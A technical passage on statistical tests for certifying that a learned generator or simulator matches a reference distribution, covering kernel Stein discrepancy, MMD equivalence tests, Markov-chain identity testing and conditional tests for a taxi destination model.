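For any smooth f in the class, the average of s(X)f(X) + f′(X) is zero when X comes from the reference, because q times that expression is the derivative of q·f, and q·f goes to zero at both ends of the line. With s(x) = −x, choosing f(x) = 1 would check that the mean is 0, and f(x) = x would check that the average of x² is 1. The KSD is the largest absolute value of this average over all f with norm at most 1 when X comes from the component.

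As with the MMD, the square of the KSD is an average over pairs, here pairs of component outputs only:

u(x, y) = s(x)s(y)κ + s(x)∂κ/∂y + s(y)∂κ/∂x + ∂²κ/∂x∂y.

For the standard normal reference and a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1, u(x, y) simplifies to κ(x, y)·(xy + 1 − 2(x − y)²). If the component produces 0 and 1, the four values of u are 1, 2, −0.607 and −0.607, which average 0.447, so the estimated KSD is √0.447 ≈ 0.67. If it produces 2 and 3, the estimate is 2.29.

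The KSD can fail to detect that a generator omits a whole cluster. Suppose the reference is an even mixture of two narrow clusters, centred at −10 and 10 with standard deviation 1, and the generator produces only the right-hand cluster. The TV is 0.5 and the MMD with σ = 1 is 0.54, but the KSD is practically zero because the slope of the log density near 10 is almost the same whether or not the other cluster exists. A tester who relies on the KSD should therefore check separately how often the component's outputs fall in each cluster.

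### Certifying closeness with a kernel

The null hypothesis in Liu and Gandy's kernel tests is that the distance, either MMD or KSD, is at least θ. Liu and Gandy give two ways to set the threshold.

The first uses a normal approximation. If the component differs from the reference, the estimated squared distance is roughly normally distributed in large samples. The tester certifies the component if the estimate is below θ² by more than 1.645 standard errors. The approximation is inaccurate for small θ, because the estimate's distribution becomes skewed as the true distance approaches zero. The usual formula can also underestimate the standard error.

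The second relies on the triangle inequality:

distance(component, reference) ≤ distance(component, sample) + distance(sample, reference).

The tester can calculate the last term but not the one before it, which is the distance between a sample and its source. The tester uses a bootstrap to estimate how large this distance is likely to be. It draws N outputs from the sample with replacement, measures the distance between this resample and the original sample, and repeats this many times. The 95th percentile of these distances is γ. The tester certifies the component if the estimated distance plus γ is less than θ. If the true distance is θ or more, the component can pass only if the sample lies farther than γ from its source, which happens about 5 per cent of the time. When the reference is a simulator, its samples add a second unknown term, which the tester can shrink by running the simulator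 more times.

For a generator that matches the standard normal reference, with σ = 1 and no sampling error from the reference, γ is about 1.09/√N, which is 0.077 for N = 200 samples.

Liu and Gandy ran each experiment 100 times at a significance level of 5 per cent. In the simplest experiment, the component and reference were normal distributions with different means. When the true KSD equalled the margin, the bootstrap test kept wrong certifications within the permitted rate even at moderate sample sizes. The normal test exceeded that rate, most clearly for small margins, although it certified good components more often. In an experiment with a restricted Boltzmann machine and 500 samples, both tests stayed within the permitted rate. With a margin chosen to give the bootstrap test 80 per cent power, that test certified a perfect component in slightly more than 80 per cent of runs, and the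 normal test certified it in every run.

The last experiment used images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. The reference consisted of images of the digit 1, and the component mixed in some images of the digit 3. The normal test again certified too many bad components. The bootstrap test kept wrong certifications within its significance level and certified a perfect component almost every time. This favours the bootstrap for safety work, though 100 runs are only a rough check, because five wrong certifications in 100 are compatible with a true rate as high as 11 per cent.

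The bootstrap guarantee also holds only in the limit of large N, and for each component separately. The MMD with a bounded kernel allows a stronger guarantee. For a Gaussian kernel, McDiarmid's inequality shows that the distance between a sample and its source exceeds 2.73/√N with probability at most 5 per cent, for any component and any N. Using 2.73/√N in place of γ requires about six times as many samples in the example above. Liu and Briol regard such bounds as too conservative for their purposes, but a regulator might accept the larger sample.

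According to *Universal Hypothesis Testing with Kernels* (2018), no bound of this kind holds for the KSD across all distributions. The difficulty is that u(x, x) = x² + 1 is unbounded, so one extreme output can dominate the estimate. Liu and Briol multiply the kernel by weights that shrink for extreme outputs, which keeps u(x, x) below a fixed value τ. Since the KSD is an MMD with u as its kernel, the strict bound then applies with K = τ.

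### Robust tests reverse the burden of proof

Robust tests, also called tolerant tests, take closeness as the null hypothesis. Liu and Briol built one from the KSD. It raises an alarm if the estimated distance minus γ is greater than θ, with the same γ as in the equivalence test. With γ = 0.077 and θ = 0.15, the equivalence test certifies the component if the estimate is below 0.073, and the robust test rejects it if the estimate is above 0.227. Anything in between is inconclusive, though a robust test used alone would let the component pass.

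*Kernel Robust Hypothesis Testing* (2022) applies a similar idea to choosing between two references. It takes the set of distributions within a fixed MMD of each reference and selects the set nearer to the data.

In one experiment, Liu and Briol contaminated samples from a standard normal distribution with outliers. The usual KSD test of equality rejected the model with high probability when 1 per cent of the data were distant outliers. The robust test, set to tolerate 5 per cent, almost never did, but its power approached 1 as the share of outliers rose well above 5 per cent.

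They set θ to ε₀√τ because they prove that replacing a share ε₀ of the reference's outputs with any other values changes the KSD by at most that amount, and that no smaller bound holds in every case. For the standard normal reference, a Gaussian kernel with σ = 1 and their suggested weights, τ is about 1.63, so tolerating 5 per cent contamination requires θ = 0.064.

The same ball also contains distributions that differ from the reference in other ways. Liu and Briol acknowledge that this reduces the power of a robust test. In another experiment, they increased θ enough to tolerate a distribution with very heavy tails, and the test could no longer reject anything. This is more dangerous in an equivalence test, because every distribution in the ball is eligible for a certificate. If the margin is derived from 5 per cent contamination, the test certifies that the KSD is below 0.064, but this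 does not guarantee that at least 95 per cent of outputs are sound.

### Choosing the margin

Liu and Gandy suggest choosing the margin to achieve a desired power. The tester picks a distance θ′ at which a component should still pass, and a probability, such as 80 per cent, with which it should do so. The margin is then

θ = θ′ + γ₉₅ + γ₈₀,

where γ₉₅ and γ₈₀ are the 95th and 80th percentiles of the bootstrap distances. For the position-error generator, with θ′ = 0, this comes to about 1.9/√N, or 0.13 for 200 samples. A generator that shifts every error by 0.3 metres has an MMD of about 0.13, so a smaller shift could earn a certificate.

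Liu and Gandy set θ′ to zero when they applied this rule to normal distributions and to the digit images. That choice is unsuitable for certification because the margin then shrinks towards zero as N grows, and any component that is not identical to the reference eventually fails, as it would in a test of equality. With few samples, the margin is wide enough to pass components that the system cannot tolerate. Liu and Gandy list a more intuitive interpretation of the margin as future work.

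For a verified system, it is safer to calculate θ from the proof and then use the power formula to find N. Suppose the specification allows a wrong-lane error with probability at most 0.15. The scaled bump gave a bound of 0.084 + 1.13θ, so θ can be at most 0.058. For a perfect generator to pass 80 per cent of the time, 1.9/√N must be at most 0.058, which requires about 1,100 samples. An imperfect generator needs more, because its true distance uses up part of the 0.058.

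### Kernel estimates of TV and related divergences

TV, KL and χ² are all f-divergences, which average some function of the density ratio p(x)/q(x). Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, use a kernel to estimate this ratio from one part of the data, then estimate the divergence from the other part. This method can estimate TV for continuous outputs, but only under smoothness assumptions. Even under the most favourable of these, the proved error bound shrinks only as N^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as many samples. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 64 million samples if the unknown constant were 1, compared with 400 at a rate of 1/√N. The assumptions also exclude the replaying generator, and samples alone cannot confirm that they hold.

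The new tests are more useful for finding faults. One experiment imitates a search for new particles, in which the reference is an exponentially decaying energy spectrum and the component adds a narrow spike. With 1,000 samples from each side, the ordinary MMD test seldom detected small spikes. A version called DrMMD detected them more often. It estimates a regularised χ² divergence, which amounts to using MMD with a modified kernel. On ripples added to a uniform density, the ordinary MMD test did best. No single test did best in every experiment, but a combined test came close to the best on the ripples.

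Ribero and colleagues also test the hockey-stick divergence, the largest value of p(A) − c·q(A) over all events A, for a chosen factor c. With c = 1 it is the TV. With c = 2, a divergence of zero means that no event is more than twice as likely under the component as under the reference, so a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 could rise to at most 2 in 10,000. This would limit rare failures much more tightly than the additive bound from TV. But any uncertainty in the estimate still adds to the bound, so an error of 0.01 would by itself allow one failure in 100 uses. With 5,000 samples, the hockey-stick test caught three of six faulty privacy mechanisms almost every time, but the other three in only 9 to 18 per cent of runs.

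The null hypothesis in all these tests is equality, or a divergence of exactly zero. Ribero and colleagues show why this is a problem with an experiment on machine unlearning, which aims to remove the influence of selected training data from a model. The ideal result is a model retrained without those data. With one exception, their tests of equality always rejected even models that had been retrained correctly but with a different batch size or fewer steps.

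Their remedy is a three-sample test that uses MMD to check whether the unlearned model is closer to the retrained model or to the original. It rejected none of the correctly retrained models and always rejected three of the four approximate unlearning methods. A tester could also use it to check whether a new generator is closer to the reference than to a known faulty version, without choosing a margin. But the null hypothesis is that the model is closer to the reference, so a model may pass only because the sample is small. Even a proven ranking doesn't provide the bound on the distance that a safety proof needs.

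## A transition table: one distribution for every state and action

Suppose a warehouse cart moves over a floor of 100 squares and obeys four commands, one for each compass direction. Its wheels sometimes slip, so the same command given on the same square can lead to different squares. To verify the cart's route planner, engineers describe its motion with a transition table that has one row for each pair of a state (the square) and an action (the command). Each row lists the probability of every next state. The table therefore has m = 400 rows, each with k = 100 possible outputs. The learned component is a simulator of the cart that takes a square and a command and generates a next square.

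Each row of the reference table is a known distribution, so detecting a TV distance of ε from it takes on the order of √k/ε² samples. For ε = 0.1 that is 1,000, ignoring constants. The number needed for all 400 rows depends on who chooses the inputs and on whether the simulator must be close to the reference on average or in every row.

### Inputs that arrive at random

Suppose the inputs in the tester's log are drawn uniformly at random from the 400 pairs of square and command. Each record of an input and the next square corresponds to one of the table's mk = 40,000 entries, so the log is a sample from a single joint distribution over those entries. The reference probability of each outcome is its table entry divided by 400. The TV between the component's joint distribution and the reference's equals the average TV over the rows, so an identity test on the joint distribution tests average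 closeness. It takes order √(mk)/ε² samples, or 20,000 for ε = 0.1.

The entries are far from equally likely, since the cart usually moves to a neighbouring square. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2016) handles this by splitting the likelier outcomes, as in the test of a single table. Splitting at most doubles the number of outcomes.

With 20,000 records, each row appears about 50 times, but testing a row on its own would need 1,000 samples. The joint test works because it combines weak evidence from all 400 rows. No test can work with fewer samples in the worst case. An example is Paninski's paired fault applied to every row, with both members of each pair in the same row. Every row is then wrong by ε, but the inputs still occur as often as they should.

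Two records can form a repeat only if they have the same input. Aliakbarpour and Silwal (2019), in *Testing Properties of Multiple Distributions with Few Samples*, show that a test can fail when no input recurs. Suppose every row of the table is uniform, but in each row the simulator always sends the cart to the same square, chosen at random when the simulator was built. The TV is 0.99 in every row, but if each row appears only once in the log, the next squares look exactly like independent draws from the uniform distribution. Aliakbarpour and Silwal avoid this problem by assuming that all rows err in the same direction, so each square is either never too likely in any row or never too unlikely in any row. One sample from each of order √k/ε² rows is then enough to tell whether all the rows are uniform or all are at least ε away.

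If the tester does not know how often each input occurs, they can take half of the log and replace each recorded next square with one drawn from the table. The altered half is then a sample from the reference with the right input frequencies, and a two-sample test can compare it with the other half. For 40,000 outcomes and ε = 0.1, this takes about 25,000 records in each half.

A related test needs no table. Suppose 400 carts should all respond to a command in the same way, but nobody has written down how. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that checking whether m unknown rows are all equal takes on the order of √(mk)/ε² or k^(2/3)m^(1/3)/ε^(4/3) samples, whichever is larger. The second expression is larger only if k exceeds m/ε⁴, which is 4 million for 400 carts and ε = 0.1, so not knowing the common row adds little to the number of samples needed.

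### Choosing the inputs

With query access, the tester can choose the square and the command. An average TV of 0.1 might mean that every row is wrong by 0.1, and then about 1,000 samples from one row are enough. It might instead mean that one row in ten is completely wrong. The tester then has to try about 22 rows for a 90 per cent chance of finding a bad one, but each needs only a few samples.

Diakonikolas and Kane cover these cases and everything in between by taking more samples per input when they test fewer inputs. Rows with a TV below ε/2 contribute at most ε/2 to the average, so if the average is ε, the other rows must contribute at least ε/2. The tester sorts possible faults into levels by size, with level j = 0 running from ε/2 to ε, level 1 from ε to 2ε, and so on up to 1. A row at level j contributes at most 2ʲε, so for some constant c, at least one level must contain a fraction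 c·2^(−5j/4) or more of the rows. Otherwise, the contributions would shrink like 2^(−j/4) from level to level and add up to less than ε/2.

For each level j, the tester therefore draws order 2^(5j/4) rows at random and tests each for a TV distance of 2^(j−1)ε. Each test takes order √k/(4ʲε²) samples, so level j takes order 2^(−3j/4) · √k/ε² samples in total. These totals shrink geometrically as j grows, so their sum is still of order √k/ε², the same as for a single row, and does not depend on m.

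The table below shows this calculation for k = 100 and an average TV of 0.1. The test draws enough rows to have a 90 per cent chance of including a bad one at the level where bad rows are numerous enough.

| TV of the faulty rows | Rows drawn | Samples per row | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 17 | 4,000 | 68,000 |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 40 | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 95 | 250 | 24,000 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 226 | 63 | 14,000 |
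| 0.8 to 1 | 537 | 16 | 8,000 |

The total is about 154,000 samples, not counting the extra ones needed to keep 915 separate tests from raising false alarms. For the cart, this is far more than the roughly 20,000 samples needed when inputs are picked at random. By this rough count, the levels need fewer samples than random inputs once the table has more than about 24,000 rows. With a million rows, random inputs would take a million samples and the levels would still take 154,000.

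Diakonikolas and Kane designed the scheme to check whether m unknown rows are all equal, which requires a two-sample test at each step. A tester with a reference table can instead use an identity test, comparing each row with its entry in the table.

The number of samples needed to certify average closeness can also be independent of m. The tester picks R rows at random, samples each one, and averages the TVs between the observed frequencies and the table. Sampling noise can only raise a row's expected TV, so with 95 per cent confidence the true average is at most the measured average plus √(log 20/(2R)). For R = 600 this margin is 0.05, however many rows the table has. Reducing the sampling noise takes more samples. With 2,500 per row, or 1.5 million in all, even a perfect simulator would have a measured average of about 0.08 if its rows were uniform.

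### One bad row among many

Suppose the simulator matches the table in every row except one randomly chosen row. The average TV distance is then at most 0.0025, well within an average-case margin of 0.1, but a test of worst-case closeness has to find that row.

Let s be the number of samples needed to detect the fault if the tester knows which row to examine. A tester with fewer than ms/2 samples can sample fewer than half of the m rows s times. Choosing rows based on earlier results doesn't help, because the good rows give no information about where the bad one is, and the bad row looks much like the others until it has about s samples. With probability at least one half, the tester has sampled the bad row fewer than s times. For Paninski's fault, s is of order √k/ε², so any test needs on the order of m√k/ε² samples in the worst case.

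Testing every row is also nearly enough. The only complication is that 400 tests have 400 chances to go wrong, so each must have an error probability of at most δ/m to keep the total below δ. With the best high-confidence tests, as Diakonikolas and colleagues show, each row then takes order

(√(k log(m/δ)) + log(m/δ)) / ε²

samples. For δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1 this is about 3,900 per row, or 1.6 million in all. Repeating an ordinary test and taking the majority answer would take about 9,000 per row.

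### One long run

A log from a working cart is often a single run, in which each move starts on the square where the previous one ended. If a fixed control rule decides which command to give on each square, the cart's motion is a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on its current state, and the table shrinks to 100 rows, one per square. The tester cannot choose where the cart goes, and successive inputs are not independent.

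Wolfer and Kontorovich (2019), in *Minimax Testing of Identity to a Reference Ergodic Markov Chain*, measure the distance between two chains by the largest TV in any row, up to a factor of two, so their test checks closeness in the worst row. The reference chain must be ergodic, meaning that after enough steps it can be in any state, wherever it started. Such a chain has a stationary distribution π, which gives the long-run share of time it spends in each state, and π⋆ is the smallest of these shares. The mixing time, t_mix, is the number of steps after which the distribution of the chain's state is within a TV of ¼ of π from any starting point.

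Up to logarithmic factors, the test needs a run of length

(1/π⋆) · max(√k/ε², t_mix).

It has four steps:

1. Calculate π from the reference table and count how often the run visits each state.
2. Reject the component if any count differs from its expected value by more than half.
3. For each state, collect the states that came immediately after it and run an identity test against that row of the table.
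4. Accept the component only if every row passes.

Because the chain has no memory, the states that follow the first n visits to a given state are independent samples from that state's row of the table. But the total number of visits depends on those samples, so conditioning on the total would break the independence. The proof therefore uses only a fixed number of visits to each state, equal to half the expected count.

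The length of the run depends only on the reference chain, even if the component gets stuck in a corner or never mixes. If the component matches the reference, it will visit every square about as often as the reference predicts. A component that stays in a corner correctly fails step 2, because the reference would have left. If the counts are about right, every row has enough data for its identity test. Learning the component's chain and comparing it with the table would take on the order of k/ε² visits to each state instead of √k/ε², and would give no guarantee for a component that is not ergodic.

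Being able to compute π⋆ and t_mix from the reference table helps the tester. Fried and Wolfer (2021), in *Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains*, point out that a known limit T on both chains' mixing times would make testing much simpler, because the tester could keep only moves about T steps apart and treat them as almost independent. But finding such a limit for an unknown chain requires a long run. *On the Impossibility of Estimating the Average Mixing Time* (2026) proves lower bounds on the run length needed to estimate even an average version of the mixing time. This average weights starting states by how often the chain visits them, and can be much shorter than the worst-case mixing time.

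### Rare squares and closed doors

If the cart visits all 100 squares equally often and mixes quickly, π⋆ is 0.01 and the formula gives 100,000 steps for ε = 0.1. This equals the total from querying 100 rows with 1,000 samples each. If the cart visits one charging bay only once in 10,000 steps, the run must have 10 million steps, because the bay's row also needs 1,000 samples.

Slow mixing matters only if t_mix exceeds √k/ε², which is 1,000 steps here. Suppose a door divides the warehouse into two equal halves and the cart passes through it about once in 100,000 steps. The mixing time is then about 35,000 steps, and the formula gives 3.5 million steps. A run of 50,000 steps would probably cover only one half and contain no information about the other.

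Wolfer and Kontorovich prove that both requirements are necessary by constructing a hard chain for each. In one chain, every ordinary state leads to a special state with the same small probability, and only the special state's row contains a fault. The tester needs √k/ε² visits to that state and must wait about 1/π⋆ steps for each. In the other chain, a third of the states are inner states, each connected to all the other inner states and to two side states of its own. The chain seldom moves between inner states, and the fault affects only one inner state and its side states. Visiting even half of the inner states takes on the order of k · t_mix steps, up to logarithmic factors. If the chain visits all states equally often, 1/π⋆ equals k, so these lower bounds match the test's requirements up to logarithmic factors.

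Many real tables are easier to test because each row lists few next states. Wolfer and Kontorovich show that we can divide each row's 2/3-quasinorm by that row's share of visits and use the largest result in place of √k/π⋆. If the cart can reach at most five squares from any square, the quasinorm is at most √5 instead of 10. With equal visits and fast mixing, the run shortens from 100,000 steps to about 22,000.

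The test can still reject a component that is very close to the reference. Suppose that when the cart is on the square next to the door, its probability of going through from north to south is 0.0005 in the reference and 0.002 in the simulation. The TV is then 0.0015 in that row and 0 in all the others. But the simulated cart spends only 20 per cent of its time in the north half instead of 50 per cent, so in a long enough run the visit counts there fall about 60 per cent short and the component fails at step 2.

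### Symmetric and reversible chains

Other results remove the mixing time from the bound by changing the distance. Daskalakis, Dikkala and Gravin proposed a distance computed by multiplying the two transition tables entry by entry, taking the square root of each entry, and subtracting the largest eigenvalue of the result from 1. For symmetric chains, which are as likely to move from a to b as from b to a, Cherapanamjeri and Bartlett showed that a run with length of order k/ε⁴ is enough, as Fried and Wolfer recount.

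Fried and Wolfer extend this to reversible chains, whose long-run behaviour looks the same forwards and backwards. Their test needs a run of length of order 1/(π⋆ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors, provided the two chains' stationary distributions are close. Wolfer and Watanabe (2023), in *A Geometric Reduction Approach for Identity Testing of Reversible Markov Chains*, reach a similar bound by splitting each state into copies in proportion to how often it is visited, which makes the chain symmetric. They note that the tolerant version was still open even for symmetric chains.

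The eigenvalue distance is not strict enough for most safety claims. Suppose both chains are symmetric, and the simulator is right in every row of the north half but wrong in every row of the south half. With the door as before, a run that starts in the north would take about 100,000 steps to reach the south half, so the eigenvalue distance is at most 0.00001. The worst-row distance counts the same fault in full.

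### A certificate for every row

An identity test in each row can detect a bad row, but it may also reject a harmless one. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead gives an upper bound on the TV in every row at once. It considers a software agent that plans with a learned world model, a table that predicts the results of each action. The learned table is known, and the tester samples the real environment. TV is symmetric, so the same calculation applies when the reference table is known and the tester samples a learned simulator. It would not carry over so easily to KL or χ², which are not symmetric.

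The tester draws N samples from each row and measures the TV between the observed frequencies and the table. With probability at least 1 − α, the true TV in every row is at most

measured TV + √((k log 2 + log(4m/α)) / (2N)).

The proof starts from the definition of TV as the largest error over all events, where an event is a set of next states. For one event in one row, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed frequency is off by more than a to 2e^(−2Na²). There are 2ᵏ events and m rows, so the chance that any frequency is off by more than a is at most 2 · 2ᵏ · m · e^(−2Na²). Setting this equal to α/2 and solving for a gives the second term of the bound, called the slack. By the triangle inequality, adding the slack to the first term gives the full bound. The other α/2 covers rewards, which Zhu and colleagues' agent may also have to learn.

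For the cart, k = 100, m = 400 and α = 0.05, so k log 2 is 69.3 and log(4m/α) is 10.4. A slack of 0.1 requires (69.3 + 10.4)/0.02, or about 3,985 samples per row and 1.59 million in all. A software simulator might produce these in minutes. A real cart would take about six months at ten seconds per trial, and someone would have to place it on the right square each time.

The number of samples needed per row depends mostly on the number of next states, k. A table with 100 times as many rows would need only 230 more samples per row, though it would also have 100 times as many rows to sample. An identity test's sample count per row grows only with √k, so the gap between the samples needed to detect a mismatch and to certify closeness widens as k grows. With 10,000 next states and 400 rows, the certificate takes about 347,000 samples per row, compared with about 31,000 for the high-confidence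 identity test, ignoring the identity test's constants.

The certified bound can exceed the true TV by up to twice the slack, because the measured TV may be too high by as much as the slack. At 3,985 samples, a perfect table with uniform rows would have a measured TV of about 0.06 in a typical row, so its certified bound would be about 0.16. To be sure of certifying a perfect table at a margin of 0.1, an engineer has to halve the slack, which takes four times as many samples.

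The tester needs far fewer samples if the known table was fixed in advance and allows only five next squares in each row. The tester can then merge the other 95 squares into a single outcome, "elsewhere". The table gives each of these squares probability 0, so the cart's probabilities for them can't be lower than the table's, and merging them doesn't change the TV distance. With k = 6 outcomes, the tester needs about 730 samples per row for the same slack, or 290,000 in all.

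### Reusing the samples

The certificate remains valid even if engineers fitted the table to the same samples used to certify it. Test data normally lose their value once someone has trained on them, but here the probability statement concerns only the sampled system and its observed frequencies. If those frequencies are all within the slack, the bound holds for every possible table at once. When the tester samples a learned simulator instead, the engineers may revise the reference table to fit it, but a retrained simulator needs new samples.

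Zhu and colleagues use this property to check many planning decisions against one set of samples. In a test with eight rows, a shared certificate covered 200 later decisions with 664 samples from the environment. Testing each decision with new samples, at the same overall error rate and power, took 350,400 samples.

Their agent follows the world model's suggestion only if the predicted advantage is larger than the certified error could explain. A fixed margin on TV would be a poor substitute, because an arbitrarily small error can reverse the order of two nearly tied actions, and even a TV of 1 does no harm if the predicted and actual next states are equally good.

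The tester can also stop sampling as soon as the bound is small enough. To allow for checking after every sample, Zhu and colleagues replace α with α/(N(N + 1)), which sums to α over all N. For the cart, reaching a slack of 0.1 then takes about 4,830 samples per row instead of 3,985, but a table with a small measured TV may meet its margin much sooner. If the environment later changes by at most β in any row, adding β to the bound keeps it valid.

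The proof does not require samples from different rows to be independent, so the certificate also works on a single run. The tester continues the run until it has seen at least N moves out of every state, then uses the first N from each. Slow mixing can make the run longer, but it does not invalidate the certificate. For the chain with 100 squares and one command per square, a slack of 0.1 requires 3,915 moves from each square. The run takes about 390,000 steps if the cart visits all squares equally often, and about 39 million if it visits the charging bay only once in 10,000 steps.

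## A taxi destination model: inputs that never repeat

The cart had 400 possible inputs, and a tester could sample the simulator at each one as often as necessary. The input to the taxi model is a trip's pick-up point, given as a pair of map coordinates, and hardly any two trips in a log start in exactly the same place. The tester usually has only one drop-off for each pick-up, and so has to combine evidence from different inputs.

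Jitkrittum, Kanagawa and Schölkopf (2020), in *Testing Goodness of Fit of Conditional Density Models with Kernels*, trained a neural network to predict where a New York taxi passenger will get out. For each pick-up point, the network gives a probability density over the map, made up of 20 bell-shaped clusters whose positions, widths and weights depend on the pick-up. They trained it on five million yellow-cab trips from January 2015, all in or near Manhattan, and used another 12,000 trips to check the result.

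The tests use whichever side has an explicit formula as the reference. Here that is the learned network, and the samples are drop-offs in the city. The same tests work when the formula is a trusted description and a learned simulator generates the drop-offs.

### Pairing trips that start close together

With many drop-offs from one pick-up point, the tester could use the kernel Stein discrepancy (KSD), which needs only the slope of the log of the reference density. Jitkrittum and colleagues extend it to single drop-offs by comparing trips in pairs. Their statistic, the kernel conditional Stein discrepancy (KCSD), is the average over all pairs of trips of

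w(x, x′) · u((x, y), (x′, y′)),

where x and x′ are the pick-ups and y and y′ the drop-offs. The weight w is a Gaussian kernel, close to 1 for neighbouring pick-ups and close to 0 for distant ones. The function u is the same as in the ordinary KSD, except that each trip uses the slope of the reference density for its own pick-up. Any unknown constant factor in the density still drops out, even if it differs from one pick-up to the next.

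The weight stops opposite errors from cancelling. Suppose that, under the reference, the distance a passenger travels north is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 km, wherever the trip starts. In reality, trips from uptown end 0.5 km farther north on average, and trips from downtown 0.5 km farther south. With an output kernel 1 km wide, u averages 0.144 over pairs from the same half of the city and −0.122 over pairs from opposite halves. If half of the trips start uptown and all pairs count equally, the overall average is only 0.011. Weighting by distance removes most of the pairs from opposite halves, so they no longer cancel the positive average from the same-half pairs.

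Under mild conditions, the true KCSD is zero only if the two sides agree at almost every pick-up location, weighted by how often taxis start there, so places where no trip starts don't affect it. To set the threshold, the tester repeatedly gives the trips random weights and recomputes the sum. The work grows with the square of the number of trips, since the sum covers every pair, and 12,000 trips make 72 million pairs.

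### Finding where the model fails

The second statistic, the finite set conditional discrepancy (FSCD), measures the mismatch near chosen pick-up points called test locations. For a location v, it replaces w(x, x′) with w(x, v) · w(x′, v), which is large only if both trips start near v.

In theory, even a location drawn at random will reveal any mismatch. With a Gaussian kernel, the mismatch is an analytic function of v, and an analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of probability 0. In practice, the mismatch may be too small to detect at most locations, so the tester looks for those that maximise the power criterion, the estimated FSCD divided by its standard deviation. Choosing the locations and running the test on the same trips would cause extra false alarms, so Jitkrittum and colleagues choose the locations using 30 per cent of the data and run the test on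 the rest.

Each test ran 300 times on simulated data at a significance level of 5 per cent. When the reference was correct, both tests raised false alarms at about that rate or below. One faulty reference had the correct noise variance of 1 almost everywhere, but it rose to 11 around a single input point. The FSCD detected this fault well with optimised locations and much less well with random ones. Another reference used a straight line for a mean that was slightly curved. The KCSD did best there, because it collects weak evidence from the whole input range. For the FSCD, random locations beat optimised ones in this case, because no location was much better than another and the search had used up 30 per cent of the data.

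For the taxi network, Jitkrittum and colleagues first computed the power criterion at two pick-up points chosen by hand. At one, the real drop-offs matched the predicted density fairly well. At the other, the network predicted several clusters of destinations that the real drop-offs did not follow, and the criterion was higher. Across further pick-up points, the criterion roughly agreed with the mismatch visible on the map.

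These scores are a guide for inspection, not test results with p-values. Jitkrittum and colleagues warn that a different choice of kernels would probably change the order of the locations. They set the width of the input kernel to the median distance between pick-ups, so a trip starting that far from a location still has a weight of 0.61, and each score mixes in trips from a large part of Manhattan. The score also depends on how many trips start near a location. With a narrow kernel, quadrupling that number roughly doubles the score for the same misfit. A quiet street with badly wrong predictions can therefore score lower than a busy station with slightly wrong ones.

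### Angles and rankings

The slope of a log density is defined for map coordinates but not for a ranking, which cannot change by a small amount. *Conditional Kernel Stein Discrepancy* (Matteucci and Kalinke, 2026) shows how to build a conditional test from any existing KSD for a given kind of output. A known KSD for discrete outputs arranges the possible values in a cycle and replaces the slope with the relative change in probability from one value to the next. Another KSD, for curved spaces, takes slopes along the surface.

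The experiments compared the Stein test with an MMD test on simulated pairs of protein torsion angles, which lie on a torus, and on rankings of six items. The MMD test replaces the outputs in half of the log with draws from the reference and then compares the two halves. Both tests kept their false positive rate to the 5 per cent level. They had similar power when the reference was too concentrated at every input. In a harder case, the reference mixed the correct distribution with the over-concentrated one in proportions of 80 to 20. The Stein test then had more power for both kinds of output, and the MMD test barely detected the fault in the rankings.

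The two tests took about the same time, though the Stein test was slightly slower on the angles. The Stein test's running time grows with the square of N, but Matteucci and Kalinke point out that known approximations for the ordinary KSD would also speed up the conditional version.

### Two logs and no formula

Suppose the tester has no formula for either side, only a log of real trips and a log of trips from a learned simulator, each with its own pick-ups. Lee, Cha and Kim (2026), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, prove that no useful test exists without further assumptions. If a test's false-alarm rate is at most α for all continuous distributions, its chance of detecting any difference is also at most α, however long the logs, which is no better than ignoring the data and rejecting at random with probability α.

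The result builds on *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2019), which proves that no valid test can detect whether two variables are dependent given a third, continuous variable. If one of the two variables is a label for the log each trip came from, testing for dependence means comparing two conditional distributions. The earlier proof treats the number of trips in each log as random, and Lee and colleagues extend it to logs of fixed size.

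The proof encodes each drop-off in the far digits of its pick-up. Suppose two logs have different conditional distributions, and one trip runs from latitude 40.7580 to latitude 40.7127. Changing the pick-up to 40.7580000000407127 moves it by less than a hundredth of a millimetre. If every trip in both logs is altered this way, the exact pick-up determines the drop-off by the same rule in both logs. The two conditional distributions are then identical, so the null hypothesis is true. But the trips are almost unchanged, so a test that rejected the original pair with probability above α would also reject the altered pair with probability above α, exceeding its permitted false-alarm rate.

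The full proof adds a little noise to keep the distributions continuous. To handle tests that examine the far digits, Shah and Peters consider many possible codes and show that, for any given test, at least one of them defeats it.

The test fails because a mixture of many codes can imitate the alternative even when no single code does. Paninski's paired fault similarly uses random coin tosses to imitate a uniform table. The failure is not explained by every alternative being extremely close to some distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, since Shah and Peters show that some alternatives are at a TV of at least 1/24 from every such distribution.

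Recorded coordinates have a limited number of digits, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. A tester could in principle compare the logs one pick-up point at a time, but that would require enough trips from each point.

Assumptions can make the problem solvable. Lee and colleagues describe a method that reweights the trips in one log until their pick-ups are distributed like those in the other, then runs an ordinary two-sample test. It works only if the tester can estimate the ratio of the two pick-up densities accurately. Shah and Peters propose predicting both the drop-off coordinate and the log label from the pick-up, then checking whether the two prediction errors are correlated. The test's false-alarm rate approaches its nominal level if the product of the two mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/N and some milder conditions hold. But the test detects only differences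 in the average drop-off that do not cancel across the city. If each log has equal numbers of uptown and downtown trips, it would miss the earlier fault that shifts drop-offs 0.5 km north in one half of the city and 0.5 km south in the other.

### Drawing from the reference at each pick-up

With an explicit reference model, the null hypothesis allows only one distribution of drop-offs for each pick-up. Trips with hidden digits violate this hypothesis because each exact pick-up leads to a single drop-off, so the test can reject them.

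Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, use the reference to obtain a level that is valid for any number of trips. With 20 imitation logs, the procedure is as follows:

1. At each observed pick-up, draw 21 drop-offs from the reference. This gives 21 imitation logs. Set one aside for comparison.
2. Measure the distance between the comparison log and the real one.
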